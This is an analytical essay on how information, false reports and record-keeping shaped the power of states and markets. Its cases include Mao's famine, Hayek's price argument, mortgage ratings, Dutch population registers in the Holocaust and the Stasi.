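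The inference also assumes that the leaders would have sent help if they had known. Fan and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that peasants were the Communist Party's main supporters, that mass starvation threatened Mao's own position, and that he eventually reversed the policy. But Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, argues from Chinese state archives that the failure of the Great Leap was soon evident and that people deliberately ignored it.

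Some of the evidence in Fan and colleagues' own study supports the same conclusion. A few local officials reported grain shortages in 1959, and the centre told them to find a solution themselves. Months later the officials replied that the problem was under control, although it had grown worse. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false harvest figures that year and lost his post, which frightened other officials into continuing to report good harvests. The leaders may well not have known the scale of the famine, but they had made it dangerous for anyone to tell them.

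### When a government stops listening to reports

Meng and colleagues put less weight on exaggeration and more on a rule that fixed each region's grain quota in advance. They calculate that in 1959, after the state had taken its share, the countryside as a whole kept enough grain to provide about 2,300 calories per person per day, and they estimate that about 800 were needed to prevent deaths from starvation. People must therefore have starved because the grain was in the wrong places. Death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, which was not true in normal years.

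In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. In a normal year, region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. One year in five, both harvests fall by 20%, to 200 and 136. The government sets quotas before the harvest, based on the average harvest it expects, and aims to give each place about 134 tons. So it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year.

In a normal year A keeps 144 tons and B keeps 141. In a bad year B keeps 107, which is still enough, but A keeps only 94 and goes hungry. A is more fertile, so it loses more tons when harvests fall by 20%, but its quota stays the same. The two regions together still grow 336 tons, enough for themselves and the city, but the city receives its full 134 tons. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the famine deaths.

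Quotas were fixed partly because verifying a harvest often took over a year, so planners relied on old figures, and partly because fixed quotas protected the government from being deceived. Before the Great Leap, local leaders had often *under*-reported harvests so that their villages could keep more grain. If the quota does not depend on this year's report, nobody can lower it by lying. But a government that ignores reports for this reason also ignores honest reports of crop failure.

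The two studies disagree about how rigid the system was. Fan and colleagues argue that it adjusted well enough to the floods of 1954 and 1956, and failed in 1959 because the centre had been misinformed. But Meng and colleagues argue that the relief of 1954 did not match each region's losses. They could both be partly right, because inflated reports would have raised the expectations used to set the quotas. Both studies agree that the centre lacked accurate figures when it needed them.

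This case supports only part of what Danzig claims. False reports ruined the government's plan to make China rich quickly, but they did not stop it from taking food from starving people. To take it, officials needed a quota and the means to enforce it, and a quota set too high was worse for the villagers than an accurate one. A different kind of false report protected some of them. Provincial officials released grain from local stores that belonged to the central government and did not tell Beijing, which would have had reason to stop them.

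### Measuring growth from space

China in 1959 was an extreme case, with an unusually powerful ruler and no free press. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looks for milder exaggeration across many countries by comparing official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, with satellite measurements of light at night. Streets, shops and factories use more light as an economy grows, and a government's statistical office does not handle the satellite readings. VOA (2022), the American state-funded broadcaster, gives the example of Korea, where the South is brightly lit and the North is mostly black.

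Martinez tests whether the extra GDP a government reports for a given increase in light depends on the type of government. His method does not assume that light measures output exactly. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Satellites to Authoritarian Regimes*, he classed countries as free, partly free or not free using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. More authoritarian governments report more growth for the same increase in light. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

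That is 35% of the growth rate, so real growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%. After twenty years of such reports, the economy would be about 30% larger in official figures than in reality.

An earlier version of the study, Martinez (2018), finds that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and access to electricity do not explain the gap. Economic structure could have mattered if, for instance, autocracies depended more on industries that give off little light. The gap is also larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country has lost its eligibility for foreign aid, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. A poor country that still hopes for aid may prefer to look poor. Martinez told VOA that journalists, opposition legislators and freedom of information requests make it harder to publish false figures in a democracy.

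The estimate is an average, so it cannot show that a particular government lied in a given year. It also concerns what governments tell the public, and a ruler who publishes a false figure may privately have a more accurate one. The study is therefore stronger evidence that autocracies deceive others than that they deceive themselves.

### How rulers look for honest reports

Some leaders look beyond the published figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then running a Chinese province and later the country's prime minister, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "for reference only". According to a leaked cable, he preferred indicators such as electricity use. This works as long as officials do not know that their superior is checking electricity use. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported claims that local officials had pressed power-plant managers to conceal how far electricity use had fallen.

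The central government had partly created Li's problem. Wallace has shown that, after the Mao era, it rewarded or sidelined provincial officials according to whether GDP rose in their province. Officials could raise the figure by falsifying it, or by building things that counted as output whether or not anyone needed them. Their superiors looked for better measures, and the officials adapted to those too. Farrell and Shalizi expect this pattern to continue if leaders turn to AI for their reports.

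Rulers can also check reports by going to see for themselves. Central leaders toured the countryside during the Great Leap Forward, but local officials usually staged what they saw. In October 1960 Mao learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture where at least a million people had died between October 1959 and April 1960. He sent colleagues to investigate other regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they found. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his native Hunan early in 1961. According to Fan and colleagues, the top leaders grasped how far officials had inflated the harvest figures only after these investigations.

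The bodyguards had an advantage over inspectors on an official tour because they could talk to their own relatives and their careers did not depend on the harvest. But a ruler has a limited number of bodyguards, and Mao sent his only after he had begun to distrust the ordinary reports. By Fan and colleagues' count, more than 14 million people had died by the end of 1960, and about two million more died in 1961.

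A more permanent solution is to have several organisations report on the same thing. Suppose three organisations each have an even chance of concealing a disaster. If they decide independently, all three will conceal it only one time in eight. If the same provincial leader controls all three, the ruler is no better off than with one. China's National Bureau of Statistics should have provided a separate check during the Great Leap, but it had no local offices of its own and relied on bureaus that local governments controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, recalled advising provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them.

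Communist governments worked hard to keep such channels separate. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues that these governments were better informed than the usual picture of the ignorant dictator suggests. Leaders could compare reports from the party, the security police and journalists who wrote confidential bulletins for them. Secrecy helped, because officials could admit to a problem without the public hearing of it. But Dimitrov mainly studies what rulers knew about popular discontent, and a government can be well informed about that while its production figures are badly wrong. Good information also did not guarantee a government's survival, as East Germany showed when it collapsed despite its enormous police files.

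These governments also encouraged ordinary people to write in with complaints. A complaint about a leaking roof or a corrupt foreman is useful to a ruler because it comes from someone who wants the problem solved and has no career in the administration to protect. In China people can also petition in person in Beijing. For years the central government counted the petitioners from each locality and held the count against local officials, assuming that well-run places produce fewer complaints. Many officials found it easier to send men to intercept petitioners and take them home by force than to treat people better. People also stop complaining when they no longer expect an answer, so a fall in complaints may mean that a government has lost their trust.

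## What do prices let a market know, and what do they miss?

Mao's officials had to report their harvests to superiors who could punish them. A farmer who sells wheat in a market doesn't have to report what he knows about the crop to anyone, but it affects the price he will accept. Prices can therefore reflect a great deal of information that no official collects. But they leave out anything that doesn't affect somebody's offer to buy or sell, and false labels can distort them just as false reports distort a plan.

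### Hayek's tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that economists had misunderstood the problem an economy has to solve. Finding the best use for everything would be a matter of logic if one mind knew every resource, technique and want, but nobody does. A government can perhaps gather scientific knowledge by appointing experts, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will soon be for sale. Such facts go out of date quickly, and official statistics omit them by lumping together things that differ in location and quality.

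Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. The few people who know about it bid more for the available tin, and the price rises. A soup company that knows nothing about the cause now finds cans more expensive, so it moves some of its soup into glass jars. This makes glass scarcer, and other users of glass adjust in turn. Most of these people never learn whether the cause was a closed mine or a new use. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches a few dials instead of the whole machine.

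*Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, a commentary on the essay, describes a price as both a message about scarcity and a motive to act on it. The motive also helps keep the message accurate. A Chinese official who exaggerated the harvest gained from the lie while other people went hungry, but a manufacturer who exaggerates his need for tin has to pay for the extra tin himself.

A price is easy to use because it leaves out the reason it changed, but sometimes people need to know the reason. If the mine will reopen next month, the soup company should buy a few jars and wait, but if the mine has closed for good, the company may need a new bottling plant. Today's price of tin might be the same in both cases. Caldwell (1997), in *Hayek and Socialism*, a history of Hayek's arguments, notes that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises thought entrepreneurs used recent prices only as a starting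 point for forecasting future ones. Hayek did not claim that prices worked perfectly, and accepted that they worked less well when slow to change.

### Could planners copy the market?

Hayek wrote the essay near the end of a long argument about socialism. Mises began the argument in 1920, after the sociologist Otto Neurath proposed running the whole economy as one enterprise without money. Mises replied that if the state owns all the machines and materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Without prices, an engineer might know six ways to build a bridge but could not tell which used the least of what everyone else needed.

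The economist Henry Dickinson answered in 1933 that planners could in principle work out the prices by solving a system of equations. Hayek objected that they would need a vast amount of data and would have to solve hundreds of thousands of equations repeatedly. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to avoid the equations. A Central Planning Board would announce a provisional price for everything, including machines and raw materials. Managers of state firms would take these prices as given, choose the cheapest way to produce, and set their output at the most profitable level. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus.

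Suppose that at 100 a ton, firms order 1,200 tons of tin and the mines offer only 1,000. The board raises the price to 110, then adjusts it again if supply and demand still don't match. Like Hayek's soup company, it doesn't need to know what caused the shortage. Lange had conceded that Mises was right about the need for prices, and joked that a statue of Mises should stand in the great hall of the socialist planning ministry (quoted in Kyn, 1968, *A Challenge to Marxian economics*). But he thought the board would find the right prices faster than a market, because it could see the whole economy.

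Hayek asked how often the board would change its prices. Lange had borrowed his method from a theory in which an economy moves towards a final resting point, but conditions in a real economy change every day, so the board would never finish adjusting prices. Hayek also thought that telling managers to produce at the lowest cost assumed they already knew what that was. Firms usually find out when a rival does the job more cheaply. Some of a good manager's knowledge is also tacit, meaning that she can use it but could not write it down for a board.

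Another question was why a manager who did not own the firm would take risks or make painful decisions. Lange replied that this question belonged to sociology rather than economics, and that salaried managers already ran the large capitalist corporations with much the same motives. The second reply has some merit, but a badly managed corporation can lose its customers and go bankrupt.

In a short 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that he would now answer Hayek by putting the equations on a computer and solving them in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age", and a poor one, because it is slow and its prices may never settle. Farmers, for example, often decide how much to plant from this year's price. Suppose each extra dollar on the price leads them to plant enough more to lower next year's price by $1.50. If the price starts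 $2 too high, it will be $3 too low the next year, then $4.50 too high, then $6.75 too low. Lange also thought that present prices were a bad guide to long-term investment because a big investment changes what people want, just as the television industry created the demand for television sets.

Lange conceded that some economic problems were too complex for any computer, and that the market could handle them. So he and Hayek disagreed less about computation than about where the data would come from. Lange refuted the claim that economic calculation is impossible without private ownership, and he was right that markets can swing without settling. But a computer can solve the equations only after someone enters what each factory can make and at what cost, and Soviet managers concealed that information. Lange's trial-and-error scheme avoided part of this difficulty, because a planning board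 can see an empty warehouse without asking anyone. The board still could not tell, however, whether a manager's costs were as low as they could be.

Hayek showed that collecting the knowledge was the harder part of planning an economy. He did not measure how well real markets collect it, and Caldwell mentions economists who consider Hayek's arguments "fuzzy". Experience has mostly supported him. Each new generation of computing, most recently AI, has revived Lange's hope that computers could replace markets, but Caldwell found few convincing examples of this working.

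### Why a price cannot reveal everything

Hayek's shipper earns a living from a fact other people have not noticed. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz turned this observation into a paradox by asking what would happen if prices already reflected everything anyone could find out.

When information costs money, a market cannot settle at a price that reveals all of it. Suppose a survey that shows what a mine's shares are worth costs $10,000. If the share price instantly reflected the result, other investors would learn it from the price for nothing, and whoever paid for the survey would be $10,000 worse off. So nobody would pay for one. But then the price would contain no information about the mine, and the first investor to commission a survey could make a large profit by trading on it.

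In their model, the price reflects some of the information but not all of it. Some traders pay for information and others try to infer it from the price. Random changes in the supply of shares keep the second group from inferring it exactly, since a high price might mean good news or just a shortage of sellers. As more traders buy the information, the price reflects more of it and each buyer gains less. Traders stop buying it when the gain only just covers the cost, which is $10,000 in the example. The price therefore stays somewhat wrong, and the error is larger when the information is more expensive.

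Prices are still useful despite the paradox, but a market depends on people who gather information, and it has to leave them some profit for doing so. If everyone assumes that somebody else has checked, the price may contain very little information, and nobody could tell that from the price alone.

### Costs and wants that the price leaves out

Other information never reaches the price, even when people have it. Suppose a power station can produce a unit of electricity for $50, and its smoke causes $30 of illness and damage in the nearby town. The station pays for coal and wages but not for this harm, so it can sell the electricity for $50. Customers use more electricity at that price than they would at $80. The price accurately reflects the scarcity of coal but leaves out the harm from burning it, so it encourages people to burn too much.

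Economists call such costs externalities. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek gave deforestation and factory smoke as examples of harm that prices do not reflect. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected could sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. A laundry could pay the factory next door to install a filter, or the factory could pay the laundry to move, depending on which had the legal right. This works for two neighbours, but a million people harmed by the smoke would struggle to agree on an offer. A government can tax the smoke instead, but officials then have to estimate the harm, and they face the same difficulties in collecting information as Lange's board.

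Prices also reflect a want only when somebody can pay for it. Hayek passes over this in his tin example, where he says that some of the tin has become "more profitably employed elsewhere" and in the next sentence describes this as a "more urgent need". The difference between profit and urgency hardly matters when two manufacturers have similar budgets. But if a rich man will pay $20 for a sack of rice to feed his horses, and a labourer with hungry children has only $5, the rice goes to the horses even though the children need it more.

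The economist Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) argues that unequal ability to pay contributed to the Bengal famine of 1943, in which two to three million people died. Sen calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and the price of rice rose much faster than the wages of rural labourers, so rice went to people who could pay for it. Other scholars, including the historian Mark Tauger, think the crop figures were unreliable and that disease had destroyed far more of the rice than Sen believed. Even if they are right, who went without rice still depended on who could afford it. The rising price reflected the shortage, but it didn't show that the people who stopped buying rice were starving.

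### Chicago's wheat grades

A price can pass on information only if buyers and sellers agree on what is being sold. William Cronon's history of Chicago, *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), describes how the city's traders reached that agreement for wheat. Farmers used to ship their grain in sacks, and each farmer's sacks stayed separate until a buyer had inspected them. Railways and steam-powered elevators made it much cheaper to pour the grain loose into large bins, but this mixed different farmers' wheat together. In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, an association of merchants, defined three broad types of wheat so that an owner could deposit grain of one type and later withdraw the same amount of that type.

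The types ignored quality, so a farmer who cleaned his wheat carefully received the same price as one who didn't. Dirty and damp wheat arrived in Chicago, and the city's wheat got a bad reputation in the East. The board soon added grades for quality and appointed inspectors. Traders could now buy and sell receipts for stored grain without moving the grain itself.

A simplified example shows how elevator owners could profit from the mixing that Farrell and Shalizi describe. Suppose wheat is scored from 0 to 100 and must score at least 70 to be sold as No. 1. No. 1 sells for $1.10 a bushel, and No. 2, the grade below, for $1.00. An elevator owner buys five bushels that score 68 for $5.00 and one that scores 80 for $1.10. The mixture averages 70, so he can sell all six bushels as No. 1 for $6.60 and make 50 cents without improving any of the wheat.

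The farmer with the 68-point wheat received the same price as a neighbour whose wheat scored 55, although the farmer's wheat was worth more to anyone who could mix it. If many elevator owners had competed for it, one would probably have offered more. But a few firms owned Chicago's elevators, and each usually had an arrangement with one railway, so the farmer had little choice. The owners also knew what was in their bins, while farmers and most traders did not.

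Hayek criticised planners for using statistics that lump together goods of different quality. The grain merchants also lumped together grain of different quality, because they could not have had a national market otherwise. Farmers benefited from cheaper transport and access to distant buyers, though the elevator owners took part of the gain.

### Triple-A

Mortgage investors in the 2000s relied on a simpler label, the credit rating. A bank would buy thousands of home loans, pool them, and sell investors rights to the repayments, divided into layers. When borrowers defaulted, investors in the lowest layer lost money first, and those in the top layer lost nothing until the layers below were wiped out. Rating agencies such as Moody's gave most of the top layers their highest rating, triple-A, which they also gave to the safest governments.

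Suppose a pool contains ten loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and that the top layer loses money only if five or more of them default. If the defaults are independent, like rolls of separate dice, the chance of exactly *k* defaults is

C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10−*k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* loans out of ten. Adding this up from five to ten gives about 0.16%, or one chance in 600. By pooling risky loans, the bank seems to have produced a very safe investment.

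Now suppose that all ten borrowers will default if house prices fall, and none will otherwise. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default, but the top layer's chance of losing money rises to 10%, about sixty times what it was before.

Real loans fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose house prices have a one in ten chance of falling. Each loan has a 55% chance of default if they fall and a 5% chance if they don't, so its overall chance of default is again 10% (0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5%). The chance that at least five of the ten loans default is about 74% if prices fall and almost zero if they don't. The top layer's chance of a loss is therefore about 7.4%. An agency could have perfectly accurate data on every individual loan and still get the rating badly wrong, because the top layer's risk also depends on how likely the loans are to default together.

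The data on individual loans was often wrong too, since many lenders wrote down whatever income the borrower claimed. Banks also pooled the lower layers of many mortgage securities into new ones, called collateralised debt obligations, and the rating agencies rated most of these triple-A. The agencies again assumed that the risks were largely separate, although the same fall in house prices would hit all the pooled securities.

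The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 it gave that rating to 30 securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. The commission blamed flawed computer models, too few staff, weak public oversight, and pressure from the banks, which paid for the ratings and could take their business to a competitor. Like the subordinates in Prendergast's model, an agency therefore had a reason to tell its customers what they wanted to hear.

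However, a downgraded security does not necessarily default. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, 2018) found that triple-A securities built directly from home loans had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, and concluded that the agencies had overrated them only modestly. The paper did not study collateralised debt obligations, which did much worse. Still, a triple-A rating was supposed to mean that investors hardly needed to think about losses, and many banks had borrowed heavily on that basis. When banks could no longer tell which securities were sound, they also stopped trusting the ones other banks held.

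Danzig cites the ratings as a warning about mislabelled data. They also fit Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox, because reading thousands of loan files was expensive and a free rating seemed to make it unnecessary. Michael Burry, a hedge-fund manager, was among the few who read the documents, and from 2005 he bet that some of the securities would fail. He made a fortune for his investors, which is how a market is supposed to pay for information. But prices hardly reflected his findings for about two years, during which banks made and sold many more bad loans. New regulation followed, as it had after earlier crashes.

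### Firms that watch their customers

Hayek admired the way prices could guide tens of thousands of people "whose identity could not be ascertained by months of investigation". A large online retailer can now identify its customers almost instantly. It can record what each one looked at, how long they hesitated and what they left in the basket, whereas the price reflects only what they finally bought.

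The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy (2017) described this change in *Seeing Like a Market*, whose title alludes to Scott's book about the state. In a passage that Danzig quotes, they point out that only states used to have the resources to track people across many settings. Firms now do this too and use the records to classify customers and workers. A person's record in one part of life can then affect them in another. For example, a history of paying bills late can affect the terms of a loan or an insurance policy.

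Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar at Harvard Business School, gave the practice its best-known name in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which traces how firms built the tools for it. In 1994 the browser company Netscape developed the cookie, a small piece of code that lets a website recognise a returning visitor. Other developers hid tiny images in web pages and emails to report when somebody opened them. Google combined such tools with its own analysis and built its business on the resulting records. Zuboff objects that Google took this information from people without asking and used it to predict, and increasingly to influence, what they would do.

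Such records can shift the gains from trade to the seller. Suppose three customers would pay at most $60, $90 and $120 for a jacket that costs $40 to make. A shop that cannot tell them apart does best by charging everyone $90. It sells two jackets for a total profit of $100. The customer who would have paid $120 saves $30, and the one who would pay only $60 goes without. A shop that knows each customer's limit can charge that amount. It sells three jackets for a total profit of $150, and nobody saves anything. This outcome is in one sense more efficient, because the third customer now gets a jacket, but the shop takes the entire gain. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that companies advising retailers on prices could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements to tailor what the shopper sees or pays.

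The price of tin was public, so anyone could use the information in it. A firm keeps its records private and profits from them partly because its customers and competitors cannot see them.

It is harder to establish how well the records let firms predict or influence what people do. The writer Cory Doctorow has argued that Zuboff too readily believes what technology companies tell advertisers about their power to persuade. An experiment at eBay supports his doubts. The company had been paying search engines to show its advertisements to people who searched for its name, and its records showed that many of them clicked and then bought something. When Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) had eBay stop these advertisements in some places, nearly all the visitors came anyway, by clicking on the free link in the ordinary search results.

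## Was it bad data that kept these systems in check?

eBay's managers had detailed records and still misjudged what their advertisements achieved. Mistakes like this are common, but Danzig makes a stronger claim, that the power of bureaucracies and markets has risen and fallen with their ability to gather data. If he is right, badly informed governments and companies should have been weak, and well-informed ones should have been hard to resist.

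"Power" can mean how well a system reaches its own goals, how well it overcomes people who resist it, or how much harm it does. Bad data doesn't necessarily limit all three. In China, for example, false harvest reports ruined Mao's plans but made the famine worse.

### The Dutch population registers

The German occupation of the Netherlands provides some of the best evidence that records help a government find people who would otherwise escape it. Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and by 1940 every resident had a personal card, which officials updated when the person moved. According to *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009), a study of how much registration contributed to the Holocaust, the Germans first planned to use these cards to list Jews. Jacobus Lentz, who headed the Dutch inspectorate of population registers, told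 them it wouldn't work. The cards recorded only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, while the Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents, and tracing everyone's grandparents through older registers would take years.

In January 1941 the Germans therefore ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Nearly all of them did, 160,820 people, many because they assumed that officials could find the information anyway. Lentz's office checked the forms and sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted them. According to the Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register*, clerks also attached a tab to each person's card to make it quick to find. In 1942 the Germans had municipalities send lists of Jewish residents and their exact addresses to the office in charge of deportations. Most Jews then either received a summons at the registered address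 or were at home when the police came for them.

The statistics also did harm. The Germans exempted Jews who were married to non-Jews from deportation, and according to their 1941 forms, 18,886 people were in such marriages. Lentz's office thought this figure was too high, so in September 1942 the Germans demanded new declarations. By the end of November only about 9,500 people had made one. Tammes suggests that thousands more might have qualified for exemption if nobody had counted the forms.

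### Would fewer records have saved more people?

*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that only 27% of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands survived, compared with 60% in Belgium and 75% in France. Historians disagree about why. According to Croes, J. C. H. Blom attributed much of the difference to the efficient Dutch bureaucracy, with its almost complete registers and hard-to-forge identity cards. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller emphasised how the Germans organised the deportations. In Belgium they used so much force at the start that many Jews went into hiding, while in the Netherlands they relied more on deception and intimidation.

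Tammes compared 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. The table gives some of his figures, plus Croes's figures for France and Belgium.

| Place | Did the authorities register Jews before deporting or killing them? | Share of Jews who died |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Yes | 18% |
| France | Yes | 25% |
| Belgium | Yes | 40% |
| Netherlands | Yes | 73% |
| Kavala (Greek region under Bulgarian rule) | Yes | 92% |
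| Romania | Only in part | 50% |
| Latvia | Mostly after the killing had begun | 95% |
| Denmark | No | Under 10% |
| Three other places | No | 90–100% |

On average, death rates were higher where the authorities had *not* registered Jews beforehand, though with so few places the difference could easily be due to chance. In much of eastern Europe, German killing squads shot Jews near their homes without compiling lists. Jews there often lived close together, and local police and residents were willing to point them out. In Vilnius the Germans demanded a list from the Jewish council, never received it, and forced people into the ghetto anyway.

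The Germans could therefore commit mass murder without registers. But registers may still have mattered in western Europe, where the Germans could count less on neighbours to identify Jews. In Lithuania, a neighbour could tell a German officer what he would have learned from a register card in Amsterdam. Danzig could reasonably call the neighbour a source of data too. His claim would then hold, but it would be much less reassuring, because the killers needed to know very little and could learn it easily.

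In Denmark, missing data probably helped save people. The Germans raided the offices of the Jewish community in August and September 1943 for names and addresses, but found little because community leaders had moved the records. When the Germans decided to arrest Denmark's 8,000 Jews, the plan leaked, a rabbi warned his congregation, and boats took about 7,200 people to Sweden. The missing records made the arrests harder, but the rescue also depended on the warning, on Danes willing to help, and on a neutral country a short boat trip away.

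Survival also varied within the Netherlands. About 52% of the Jews registered in Enschede survived, but only 12% of those in Winschoten. Croes and Tammes conclude that registration does not explain the high Dutch death rate, because every municipality registered Jews in the same way. I think this goes too far, because a register that every town had could have lowered survival in both Enschede and Winschoten, even though it cannot explain the difference between them.

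The local figures do show that registered people could still survive. Once someone had left the address on their registration card, the card was of little use, and the Germans needed people to search for them. Croes finds that fewer Jews survived in municipalities where more of the police were pro-German. He estimates that at least 12,000 Jews were caught in hiding in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, although similar numbers hid in each country. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who worked for bounties seized about 8,370 people, some of whom were in hiding.

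### East Germany in 1953 and 1989

In June 1953, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, failed to foresee a national uprising, and the ruling party survived because Soviet tanks crushed the revolt. By 1989 the Stasi was much larger, with detailed files, about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 16 million people. The government was far better informed than in 1953, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept his troops in their barracks, and the party lost control within a few weeks that autumn.

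Danzig could reply that the Stasi collected a lot of information but not the right kind. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) supports him, arguing that the Stasi gave the party a distorted picture of society because its officers shared the party's ideology, and that this picture encouraged the leaders to reject reform. Even during the revolution, the Stasi believed the party could win people over by explaining its policies more vigorously.

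Even unbiased officers might have been surprised. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argues that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. Each therefore underestimates how many others feel the same way, and a minor event can set off a revolution that almost nobody expected.

Suppose ten people in an office all dislike the government. Anna is willing to protest alone. Bernd and Clara will each join if they see two others protesting. The other seven each have a different threshold, from three protesters up to nine. Anna protests, nobody joins her, and the office looks loyal. Now suppose some small event makes Bernd slightly braver, so that he needs to see only one other protester. He joins Anna, Clara joins the two of them, the next person joins the three, and soon all ten are protesting.

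An informer could have correctly reported that all ten disliked the government and still not have been able to predict this. He would also have needed to know how many protesters each person was waiting for, which they may not have known themselves. Opposition leaders can be just as surprised. Kuran told the online magazine Persuasion that a few weeks before the Russian revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would not live to see it.

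Kuran's theory fits well with East Germany, where the Monday marches in Leipzig grew from a few thousand people in September to about 70,000 on 9 October. But the theory is hard to test because almost any unexpected revolution would fit it. It also doesn't explain why the government let the marchers go home. The authorities knew when and where the march would take place, and they had thousands of armed men in the city. Andreas Glaeser, who interviewed former Stasi officers and the dissidents they had watched, says the Stasi was always well informed about dissident activity. He asks why the officers did not defend socialism by force, and looks for the answer in how their everyday experiences had changed their understanding of socialism.

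Accurate information can even help remove a ruler. Dimitrov describes a dictator's dilemma, in which a ruler with a distorted picture of discontent cannot judge how much to repress and how much to concede. In Bulgaria in 1989, security reports clearly showed senior officials that discontent was growing, which helped persuade some of them to overthrow their leader, Todor Zhivkov.

### The East India Company in Bengal

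The English East India Company was badly informed and still dominated millions of people. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where at least 20 million people lived. Letters from Calcutta took about six months to reach the directors in London. The Company's officials in Bengal did not know how much tax the land could yield, so in 1772 they began auctioning the right to collect it. Many winners bid too much and could not pay.

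This ignorance did little to protect taxpayers. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal soon after the famine of 1769 and 1770, said it had killed about a third of the population, though some historians think far fewer people died. He told the directors that the Company had nevertheless collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, because its agents had forced people to keep paying. As in China in 1959, the collectors could take what they demanded without knowing how much people had left.

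Bad information did more damage to the Company's own finances. Robert Clive, whose victories had given it control of Bengal, told the directors to expect a surplus of more than £1.6 million a year. Shareholders voted themselves higher dividends, but the Company spent much of the money on wars and administration. In 1772, during a wider credit crisis, the Company ran out of cash and asked the government for help.

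Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and imposed conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about India. In 1784 another Act placed the Company's political and military decisions under a government board. The false forecast helped bring the Company under control, but only because it left the Company in debt to a government strong enough to set terms.

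Bad forecasts nearly bankrupted the Company, which supports Danzig if power means reaching one's own goals. But the Company's history counts against him if power means overcoming resistance from people who can do little to fight back or leave.

### The people rulers needed

In December 1942 the Germans wanted to use the Dutch population registers to call up men for work in Germany. Karel Frederiks, the most senior official at the interior ministry, refused and threatened to resign, according to *Afrekening met de ‘Nederlandse paradox’ in de Holocaust*, an article in the Dutch opinion weekly Wynia's Week. He thought that mayors and clerks would not accept this use of their records. None of the registry officials had protested against registering the Jews, and by then the deportations had been going on for six months.

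The registers could have served either purpose, but the Germans needed Dutch officials to run them. This gave Frederiks some influence, which he used for the labour conscripts. In February 1941, workers in Amsterdam went on strike against the persecution of Jews. The Germans suppressed the strike brutally, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) says that Nazi policy then hardened. Needing cooperation limits a ruler only if people who care about the victims withhold it and the ruler cannot easily force them to give it.

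Wars between states have given ordinary people more influence of this kind. In 1918, after Britain conscripted millions of men, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Men who had served in the war could vote from age 19. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compare tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries. They find that governments taxed the rich most heavily around the time of wars fought with mass armies, and argue that people who had to fight could demand that the rich sacrifice too.

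If needing taxpayers also restrains rulers, governments that rely on oil money should be less democratic. Michael Ross found this pattern in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared countries around the world. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that becoming more dependent on oil or minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Countries that found oil may have already differed from the others.

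A ruler who needs people may also force them to stay. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that landowners have most reason to want forced labour when workers are scarce and land is plentiful, because free workers would leave or demand high wages. Russian landlords lost peasants to other estates and to the open frontier, and in 1649 a new legal code bound peasants to their lords permanently. Officials used tax and census registers to decide which lord could reclaim a runaway, so better records made it easier to stop peasants from leaving. Once peasants could not leave, the landlords' need for their labour no longer protected them.

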